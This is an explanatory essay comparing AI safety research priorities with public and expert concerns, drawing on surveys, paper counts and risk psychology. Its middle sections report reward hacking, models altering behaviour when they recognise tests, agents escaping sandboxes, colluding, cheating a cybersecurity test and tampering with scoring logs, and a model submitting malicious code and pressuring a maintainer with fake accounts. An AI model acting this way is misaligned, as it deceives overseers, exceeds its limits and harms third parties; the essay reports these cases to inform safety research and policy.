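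*The Singapore Consensus* lists research problems rather than reviewing risks. The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines ideas from the first *International AI Safety Report* with research agendas from companies, governments and academics, and sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

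In the 2026 update, Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, preparing society for failures that prevention doesn't stop, because incidents had become more common. They also grouped the priorities under seven policy areas. One is mental health, where they want real-world trials of chatbots' effects and gradual release, as with new medicines. None of the seven is about jobs or privacy, though the document covers only technical research.

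The organisers reached this consensus by circulating and revising drafts rather than holding a vote, so it doesn't show how strongly participants felt about each problem.

### Four technical problems

Like the agent that ignored the coin, a model may learn something its developers didn't intend. If it learns to raise its score in a way nobody wanted, researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a customer service model rewarded for closing complaints could learn to close them without answering them. The same flaw does more damage in an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, because the agent can act on it many times before anyone checks.

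Tests before release are supposed to catch such problems, but some models recognise tests and change their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave worse when it doesn't think it is being tested.

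Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes loss of control harder to rule out. If the supervising model misses or hides a problem, the people in charge may not find out. Researchers want ways to check the supervising models. They also want models to write out their reasoning honestly and in words people can read, so a monitor can spot a bad plan before the model acts on it.

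Misuse is different because the model does what its user asks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one cybersecurity competition, an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. People can use this skill to attack software as well as to repair it.

Safeguards on the leading commercial models may delay misuse by only a few months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are three to 12 months behind the leading models. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

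### Two incidents in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The models were agents taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

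OpenAI had put each agent in a separate sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, says that within four hours they found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. Roughly 700 agents coordinated to do things that none could have done alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

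One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That description is understandable, because the agents pursued a goal their developer had not intended and interfered with the records that would have exposed them. But chasing a high score in a hacking test seems very different from seeking power, and it seems that better isolation would have stopped the agents. The attack was not a loss of control in the safety report's strict sense, because OpenAI regained control. It comes closer to the European Union's wording, which covers humans losing the ability to direct a model reliably.

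In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm. The model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

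In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

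Researchers have worried that a model might behave well because it has recognised a test, but Mythos 5 behaved badly and cited the test as justification. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may not be real.

### What safety researchers publish

Conference papers give a very different picture of the field's priorities from its warnings. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, and overtook papers on AI ethics. These are some of the main subjects of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years:

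| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

The top three subjects account for 72% of the papers and the bottom four for 1.3%, or 28 papers. Those 28 may not be the only ones relevant to catastrophic risk, because each paper could have only one main subject. A study that looks inside a model for signs of deception, for example, would probably count as interpretability. Developers and government institutes also publish a lot on their own websites, as they did with the investigations of the July incidents, and some findings about biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish.

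In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included research from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, dated from January 2020 to March 2025. Using a keyword search and a check by a language model, they identified 1,178 papers, about one in eight, as research on safety or reliability. The companies' work concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release.

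Far fewer papers dealt with what happens once people use the products. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Strauss and colleagues counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, dividing the credit for joint papers by the number of authors. They found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

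These low counts have the same weakness as the studies of search phrases. To find papers on how AI affects behaviour, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion". They would have missed a study of teenagers' attachment to chatbots that used none of those words. They also left out system cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of new models. Researchers probably do neglect the subject, but less than these counts suggest.

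### Researchers who put present harms first

Researchers who study bias, privacy and accountability usually call their field AI ethics, and they rarely work with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship across 6,442 papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, more than would be expected by chance.

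Critics of the safety agenda argue that its focus on unlikely catastrophes draws talent and funding away from helping people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. A common complaint against the critics is that engineers can't do much with a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" unless someone turns it into a specific change to a model.

Silva and Oduro go further and argue that the field's idea of catastrophe depends on whose harm counts. They point to a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and to language models that show prejudice against African American dialect. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. They acknowledge that this is partly because they classified most research on social bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial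 harm in the language of safety. Some of the others were about harm from safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English.

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, has replied to such criticism that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true of the size of the harm, but a decision about research also depends on how likely the harm is and how much the research would help:

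expected benefit = P × H × r

Here P is the chance of the harm, H is its size, and r is the share of the expected harm that the research would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and one project would cut that chance by a tenth. That project would save 1,000 lives on average. Suppose also that a faulty hospital system is certain to kill 5,000 people, and a second project would prevent half of those deaths. The second project would save more lives, 2,500. But if the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the first project would save a million lives on average, far more than the second. Nobody can measure P or r well for a catastrophe that has never happened, so reasonable people can disagree about which project should come first.

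The Delphi study did not ask about r, so its ranking of dangers does not show what to fund first. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) tried to fill this gap for technical research by asking 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 on their importance and on how much progress US$10 million could buy.

Even in ethics research, few papers are about labour or surveillance. Of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted, 1,778 were about fairness and discrimination, 58 about labour and data work, and 27 about surveillance and policing. Economists and lawyers presumably publish on these subjects elsewhere, so papers at an AI conference are a poor measure of how much experts care about jobs.

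AI experts also disagree about the risk of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made the others more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read them.

### How much do employers and funders shape the agenda?

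Companies have good reasons to favour some kinds of safety research over others. Alignment training makes a product more useful, while a study showing that the product gives bad medical advice could be used in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues argue that such incentives, together with some researchers' belief that extinction matters most, explain much of the gap in research on everyday use. Company research also has more influence than its volume suggests. The five companies wrote fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the six universities, but their papers received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities' papers.

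The figures only partly support this explanation. University researchers don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers covered the neglected areas, compared with 4% for the companies. If commercial pressure on authors were the main cause, the difference should be larger. Bias fits the explanation better, since Strauss and colleagues found that universities produced almost all the influential research on it.

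Companies can also shape university research indirectly, because they hold the records of how people use their products. A university team can download an open model and study its insides without permission, but it needs a company's cooperation to study a million private conversations. This may be one reason interpretability is the largest subject in the conference papers. Conferences probably add to the effect, since measuring a model is much quicker than following its users for a year. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people.

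Company rules may also influence research. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Silva and Oduro note that most such frameworks require action if a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or could escape control, but not if it discriminates. They argue that researchers then build the tests that the frameworks call for. That is plausible, but they didn't trace any grant or project to a framework, and companies may instead have taken their list of risks from researchers.

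Even independent investigators depend on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues could examine the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI decided what to black out in their report. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But outsiders can investigate only the incidents that a company discloses.

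## Where do public concerns and expert priorities agree, and where do they differ?

AI experts and the public share many worries. When the Pew Research Center asked both groups the same questions, they were about equally worried about false information and biased decisions, and similar shares wanted more control over AI in their own lives. They disagreed most about jobs. But most of the experts in such surveys are general AI specialists, whose views can differ from those of safety researchers. In a German study, for example, AI academics thought people losing control of AI was much less likely than the public did.

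### What worries both groups

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew recruited the public through a random sample of home addresses. It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

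Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The table shows how many in each group were extremely or very concerned about particular problems.

| Problem | Public | Experts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI to impersonate others | 78% | 65% | +13 |
| Misuse of personal information | About 70% | About 60% | About +10 |
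| False information from AI | 66% | 70% | −4 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | About 58% | About 52% | About +6 |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | +20 |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | +31 |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Impersonation, false information and misuse of personal data were the top three worries in both groups. The four-point difference on false information is only slightly larger than the difference of about 3.5 points that sampling error alone could produce.

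Job loss ranked only sixth among the public's concerns, just ahead of bias, but it stands out because so few experts shared the worry. However, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% nationally. Jobs also came first in Vendo Digital's study of British searches. The two American surveys were more than a year apart and offered different lists of fears, so it's hard to say whether jobs rose in the public's ranking.

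The public was more worried in general. On average across the seven problems, about 63% of the public and 52% of the experts were highly concerned. With that 11-point difference subtracted, the public was still more concerned than the experts about jobs (by 20 points) and human connection (by nine), while the experts were more concerned about bias and false information.

Experts and the public differed more in their hopes for AI than in their fears. Among experts, 84% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%. Experts' high hopes help explain why only 15% of them were more concerned than excited overall, even though 70% were highly worried about false information.

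The public and experts differ in their predictions about AI's benefits, but they agree on a good deal about what to do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), they are divided over almost every prediction about AI, though both expect it to be bad for elections and for people's relationships. In Pew's surveys, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Similar shares, 55% and 57%, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

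The public's overall mood about AI has hardly changed since 2024. In June 2026, 9% of American adults were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The experts' answers are now two years old, and rapid progress since then may have changed their minds in either direction.

### Training AI without asking

Most people in both groups also object to companies training AI on people's data without permission, but opposition is more common among the public. Loakman and Lin found that 90% of their public respondents opposed it and 4% were in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of their AI practitioners.

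Loakman and Lin discuss this as a result about copyrighted work, but they asked about the use of "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". A person could object to a company using their holiday photos without having a view on copyright.

The practitioners in this study were much gloomier than Pew's experts. Only 33% expected AI to have a good effect on society in the long term, compared with 56% of Pew's experts, and 46% thought its effect was already bad. In the study's public group, 83% thought so. Both groups were small and consisted mostly of European volunteers, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

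### A disagreement about jobs

In Pew's surveys, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years. But the two groups made similar predictions about particular occupations:

| Occupation | Public expecting fewer jobs | Experts expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
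| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% |
| Doctors | 28% | 18% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

The average across the ten occupations is 45% for both groups, so the experts did not generally doubt that AI could replace workers. They were much more likely than the public to expect losses among truck drivers and lawyers. They may have expected more new jobs to make up for the losses, since 19% thought AI would increase the total number of jobs, compared with 5% of the public. This explanation is tentative because ten occupations are a small part of the economy.

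A German study supports the same conclusion. Brauner and his colleagues had previously asked the German public to rate 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 1,100 members of the public with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. People rated how likely each outcome was on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

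| Within ten years, AI ... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +91 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| favours certain groups of people | +13 | +67 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |
| creates many jobs | −31 | +16 |

Compared with the public, the experts thought AI was more likely both to destroy many jobs and to create many. Asked how good or bad it would be if AI destroyed many jobs, the experts gave an average rating of +3, which is neutral, while the public gave −34.

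### Loss of control

Pew's seven problems did not include loss of control. The closest Pew came was to ask how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Among the public, 35% thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of experts. "Major harm" could mean anything from a series of fatal car crashes to human extinction, so the answers reveal little about people's views on catastrophic risk.

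When the German study asked about loss of control, the public thought it more likely than not, while the experts, who were AI academics, thought it unlikely. The public was therefore closer than the academics to the researchers who treat loss of control as a priority. A survey of "AI experts" can make the safety agenda look less widely shared than it is.

The 42-point difference is imprecise because each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. If the experts' answers about control varied as much as their answers in general, the true difference could be from about 14 to 70 points. The language of the survey could also have changed how strong a statement sounded, since the public took it in German and the experts took it in English.

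The public's answers about extinction call for even more caution. The public's average ratings for all 71 statements were closer together than the experts', and people who are unsure tend to choose answers near the middle. A score of −20 could come from many people with no real opinion, as well as from people who thought extinction fairly possible. Such middling answers would also explain why the public gave criminal misuse a lower score than the experts did. They can't fully explain the result on control, where the two groups' averages were on opposite sides of the middle.

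Evidence from the US also suggests that the public cares about control of AI. According to a summary of Wiblin's interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, much of Americans' apprehension comes from fears that AI will degrade human abilities and that nobody can control it.

### How much change do people expect?

People who expect rapid progress have more reason to think about risks that only very capable AI would pose. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

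The surveys took place in August 2026 and covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. On average, staff expected AI to do the work in 75% of their working hours by 2030, while employed adults expected 28%. Some of this difference is probably because AI can already do much of a programmer's job at an AI company, but not much of a care worker's.

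Anthropic's staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their job also expected more people to be out of work, and the link was similar. The staff expected AI to take over much more of their work, so they may have been more pessimistic about unemployment than the public, which would be the reverse of Pew's result for experts in 2024. The experts in the two surveys were very different people, and Anthropic's staff may also know more about upcoming models or have more reason to believe in their employer's products.

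### Matching everyday worries to research topics

Surveys can compare the two groups only on worries that both were asked about. For other worries, someone has to judge whether an everyday concern and a research topic are about the same problem. In the table, "documented" means that both groups were asked about the problem in a survey or that experts have named it among their own concerns. "Interpretation" means that the match is a judgement about how similar the two ideas are.

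| Lay concern | Closest expert topic | How they compare | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a say over AI in one's own life | Personal control and opt-outs | Same problem | Documented |
| False answers from a chatbot | Reliability | Same problem | Documented |
| An off switch for AI features | Human oversight | Similar problem in different words | Interpretation |
| A tool that detects AI-made text or images | Content provenance | Same problem in different words | Interpretation |
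| A scam using a cloned voice | Fraud and cyberattacks | Shared problem at different scales | Documented |
| Losing one's own job | Effects on the labour market | Shared problem at different scales | Documented |
| Relying on AI to think | Effects on human autonomy | Shared problem at different scales | Documented |
| The price of a subscription | None | No clear match | Interpretation |
| None | Models that deceive their evaluators | No clear match | Interpretation |

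An off switch for users only partly matches what researchers mean by human oversight. Someone who turns off an AI summary no longer sees it, but the model keeps running for everyone else. Oversight researchers study whether people can stop or correct the model itself, and a company could give every user an off switch yet be unable to control its own models. Both concerns are about whether people can refuse what an AI system does, and an expert who worked in government told Pew's interviewers that companies should give people a way to opt out.

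The public's interest in AI detectors is fairly close to experts' interest in content provenance, which means keeping a record of where a picture, recording or text came from, for example by attaching information to a photograph when someone takes it. A detector can only estimate from the finished work whether AI was used, so a provenance record would be more useful to a student wrongly accused of using AI.

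Scams and cyberattacks differ in scale but can use the same techniques. In the earlier example, a stranger called Marta's mother using a copy of her grandson's voice. An attacker could use the same technique to get a hospital employee's password and shut down the hospital's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies both kinds of harm as malicious use, and research on stopping AI impersonation could help with both.

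Researchers' concern about models that mislead their evaluators has no clear counterpart among everyday worries, since people who search for "can AI lie" are probably thinking of made-up answers. The public might well care about this problem if they heard about it, but the surveys that compared both groups didn't include a question on it.

### What Paul Slovic found about risk

Experts and the public disagreed about risk long before AI. In the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while a panel of 15 risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd.

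The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year. The other groups' rankings did so less closely, partly because people didn't know how many died, but also because their idea of "risk" seemed to include more than deaths. When Slovic's team asked them to estimate annual deaths, they agreed with the experts more closely than when they ranked risk.

Slovic found that two broad qualities accounted for much of what laypeople considered besides the number of deaths when they judged a hazard's risk. The first, which he called dread, is higher for hazards that people can't control, that could kill many at once, or that harm some people while benefiting others. The second is how unknown a hazard is, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. Nuclear power scored high on both, while X-rays caused little dread.

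Loss of control of AI would presumably score high on both too. Slovic's work therefore predicts that people will rate it as a serious risk when a survey describes it, even if they seldom think of it otherwise, and surveys roughly show this. Slovic's work also suggests why the public might worry more than experts about job losses, since the workers who lose their jobs may not be the ones who profit from AI.

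But AI safety researchers don't fit the nuclear comparison, because they are experts who focus on an unfamiliar, potentially catastrophic hazard. They can't rank loss of control by annual deaths because it hasn't killed anyone, so they have to rely on arguments and experiments that other experts may reasonably find unconvincing. Slovic's expert panel was also very small. In 2001, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright argued that later studies had provided little solid evidence of a general difference between experts and the public.

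Slovic and Ali Alhakami also found in 1994 that people tend to see useful technologies as safe and risky ones as useless, though a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Brauner and colleagues found the same tendency for AI. The correlation between perceived risk and benefit was stronger among the public (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). The public's low hopes for AI and its greater fears may therefore be partly the same attitude, since a person who dislikes AI may rate it badly on every question.

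Brauner and colleagues also conclude that experts give less weight to risk than the public does when judging AI overall, but this result depends on the analysis used. In their analysis of individuals, perceived benefits had about 3.2 times as much influence as perceived risks among experts and about twice as much among the public. In their analysis of the 71 statements, risk had almost the same influence in both groups.

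### Time, vocabulary and the power to act

Safety researchers may prioritise dangers that seem too remote to worry most people. If a researcher thinks a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the chance is about 5% over ten years and 22% over 50. The researcher could sensibly spend a career on that risk even if someone choosing what to worry about this month could sensibly ignore it. Time horizons can't explain why the two groups made different predictions about jobs, however, because Pew asked both about the same 20-year period.

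Vocabulary also helps explain why few people search for "alignment" or "content provenance", even when they care about the underlying problem. But Pew's two groups read the same words, so their differences must have some other cause. The groups could still have understood some words differently. A statistician means something slightly different by "bias" than a job applicant does, though "job loss" is less open to different readings.

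What people can do about a problem seems to influence their searches and research plans more than their survey answers. A parent can look up how to delete a child's chatbot account, and an engineer can test a new way to monitor a model, but neither can easily do the other's task. In a survey, both can say how worried they are about a problem even if they can't do anything about it.

Feeling powerless probably explains at most a small part of why the public is more concerned about AI than experts are. In Pew's surveys, 59% of the public and 46% of experts felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. That 13-point difference is much smaller than the 36-point difference in overall concern.

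### Would people worry less if they knew more?

Nearly all the experts Pew surveyed (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had used one, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. One could conclude that people will worry less about AI as they get to know it.

The trend since then doesn't support this. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. Use had spread quickly, yet the share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited was almost the same as in 2024.

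The evidence on how understanding AI, as opposed to just using it, relates to people's views is also mixed. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in technology and those who didn't. Brauner and colleagues describe one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did. The students chose to study computers, so they may have trusted AI more from the start.

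Learning more about AI could also make the public worry more about some things. The German experts were considerably more confident than the public that criminals would misuse AI and that it would favour certain groups. If the public came to share the experts' view, people might worry less about extinction and more about crime and discrimination.

### Values and money

The public and experts sometimes make similar predictions about AI but differ in how much they worry. In Pew's surveys, 47% of the public and 43% of experts expected AI to have a negative effect on personal relationships, but 57% of the public and 37% of experts were highly concerned about less connection between people. The questions were slightly different, and half of each sample answered the first one, but different expectations don't seem to explain most of the gap in worry.

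Experts expect more people to form relationships with AI than the public does. Stanford HAI reports that experts forecast that 30% of American adults will use AI companions daily in 2040, while the public forecasts 20%. Perhaps the experts consider this acceptable in exchange for better medicine and easier work, or perhaps they expect other people's relationships to suffer more than their own.

Some experts are more worried about AI's effect on relationships. Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of American adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. They say the public shares core concerns that technologists, policymakers and scholars raised in the pair's earlier report. Those experts were answering questions about human resilience, so they may have been more interested in the subject than the average AI engineer.

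In Pew's research, 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. AI experts have skills that employers want, and some own shares in AI companies. Loakman and Lin suggest a similar reason for practitioners' greater support for training without consent, since easier access to data could help their careers. They combined the results for academics and industry staff, so readers can't check whether the people with the most to gain were the most supportive.

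University experts trusted companies much less than experts in private companies did. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private companies. The share among the public was 59%, almost the same as among university experts.

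Where experts worked made much less difference to their hopes for AI. Among university experts, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of industry experts and 17% of the public. Even experts without a company salary were 38 percentage points more hopeful than the public, so working for an AI company explains only a small part of the difference. This doesn't rule out self-interest, since university experts can also benefit from AI through grants, promotions and consulting.

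Safety researchers' funding and influence may grow when people take catastrophic risk seriously, which could push them towards more alarming conclusions. Those who work for AI companies may also have reasons to reassure the public. Pew did not report results for safety researchers separately, so we can't tell from its surveys which pressure is stronger.

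## Should public concern shape the safety agenda?

Public concern should influence which harms the safety agenda covers and how much risk people have to accept. It is a poorer guide to which technical problems need research, since few people outside the field know what those problems are. Search counts are a bad measure of public concern for either purpose.

The dispute is about legitimacy, which here means whether the people affected have good reason to accept who sets the priorities and how. A priority can be sensible without being legitimate. Suppose a company's directors privately decide to spend their whole safety budget on preventing biological attacks. They may have chosen well, but a nurse in Lagos who faces the risks they left out can't learn their reasons or challenge the decision.

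Not every choice needs public approval. A university team can study how models represent lies without imposing anything on anyone. But a government that delays a useful model, or lets a company release a dangerous one, is deciding for millions of people and owes them more of an explanation.

### Three reasons to ask the public

Around 1990 Daniel Fiorino, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, considered the same problem for hazards such as nuclear power. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, he asked whether a technological society could remain democratic. In an article on citizen participation, he argued that the standard ways of assessing environmental risk tended to reflect technocratic rather than democratic values. He gave three arguments for letting the public take part in decisions about risk, and each applies to AI.

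His moral argument was that leaving risk decisions to technical experts conflicts with democratic ideals, because people are owed a say. This argument seems strong for AI, since someone who never uses a chatbot can still lose work to one, or die in an attack planned with AI. But people can have a say without controlling every decision. Hardly anyone has voted on how to test car brakes, but most people accept the tests because elected governments set the rules and can change them. The United States has no federal law that sets such rules for the most advanced AI models.

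Fiorino also argued that ordinary people's judgements about risk can be as sound as experts', or sounder. The best example for AI may be emotional dependence on chatbots. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on it up to March 2025, by which time searches for "AI suicide" had already peaked twice. Families noticed the problem early because it was happening in their homes, but they had no such chance to notice that models can recognise safety tests. The argument therefore applies well to harms in everyday use but poorly to decisions about how to evaluate a model.

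His practical argument was that people are more likely to accept a decision if they had a real part in it. For example, a slowdown in AI development could delay a medicine, and patients might tolerate the wait better if other patients had helped decide on the slowdown. A company can abuse this argument by holding a consultation after it has already decided. One check is to ask what the organisers would have done differently if the public had given another answer.

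### Dangers that few people look up

The main argument against following public concern is that it often arises after a disaster. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 74% chance of not happening in a given 30-year period, so many adults will never have seen one. Nobody has seen AI permanently escape human control. If that could happen only once, a research agenda based on what people search for would address it too late.

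Pandemics look like a good test of public concern. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared about three months later. If hardly anyone had been searching for pandemics before then, this would be a case of experts seeing a real danger that the public ignored.

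There seems to be no published study of this. A quick look at Google Trends could mislead, because the March 2020 peak is so high that almost every earlier month would round to zero. A fair test would request the years before 2020 separately and compare "pandemic" with an anchor term such as "earthquake". It would also have to include expert warnings about disasters that never came, because choosing only the warning that came true makes experts look better than they are.

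Searches for "AI extinction" have stayed low despite prominent warnings, as the chart by Trippenbach and colleagues showed. Searches would be low if the public were neglecting a real danger, but also if the danger were imaginary.

Low public attention is poor evidence that a risk is small, but that doesn't mean experts should set the safety agenda alone. Few Californians look up building codes, yet they can elect officials who require builders to prepare for earthquakes.

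### Are public fears mistakes or values?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a well-known case for expert judgement in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, arguing that mental shortcuts and social pressure inflate people's fears. After a plane crash, for example, flying seems more dangerous because the crash is easy to picture. Sunstein wanted agencies protected from politics to have more authority and to weigh the costs and benefits of each rule.

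In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that people's views of risk also express their ideas of a good society. Two people can read the same figures on gun deaths and disagree about gun control because one cares more about self-reliance and the other about collective protection. An agency that tries to correct the public's mistakes may therefore be overruling people's values.

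Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that these cultural differences themselves result from limited reasoning, partly because people pick up beliefs from those around them. He also pointed out that people sometimes neglect serious risks, which safety researchers could cite to argue that the public worries too little about loss of control. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that experts have cultural worldviews too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing what the public thinks.

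In *Key Insight*, Kahan (2016) traces one of his best-known experiments to this dispute. About 1,100 Americans had to draw a conclusion from a small table of numbers. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better at maths got the answer right more often. When the same numbers were about gun control, those best at maths were the most divided along political lines. This suggests that skill with numbers doesn't protect people from bias, though attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, and the participants weren't professional regulators.

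Sunstein is right that a sincere fear can rest on a factual error, which good values don't fix. But his method depends on reasonable estimates of costs and benefits, and experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control of AI. This makes his method least reliable for the danger that safety researchers most want the public to leave to them.

Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to choose between values. Suppose that releasing a medical AI model now, instead of in six months, would save 2,000 lives through earlier diagnosis but add a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million people. The added risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, so a regulator who counted only expected deaths would release the model now. Someone who thinks a society should accept more expected deaths to avoid a small chance of mass death would wait. Experts can supply the numbers, but they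 have no special authority over the choice.

*Fear of Democracy*, by Braman, Kahan, Slovic and others, concedes that leaving the choice to experts may keep the law out of a bitter fight over whose vision of society prevails. But it still favours procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews.

### Why searches make a poor vote

Search counts don't meet that standard, even though millions of people contribute to them. More than two billion people have no internet access, and someone who looks up the same fear every week is counted every week.

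Search counts are also easy to manipulate. The phrase "AI safety research" gets about 140 American searches a month, so five extra searches a day would roughly double its total. Nobody has much reason to do this now. If a government divided its research budget according to search volume, advocacy groups would have a reason to inflate the counts for their causes, and any group with a programmer could automate the searches.

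It is often unclear what people who search for a topic want done about it. A person who types "AI regulation" may want more of it or less. A person who types "AI job losses" hasn't said whether they would accept higher prices or slower medical research to prevent them, and may never have heard a good argument on the other side.

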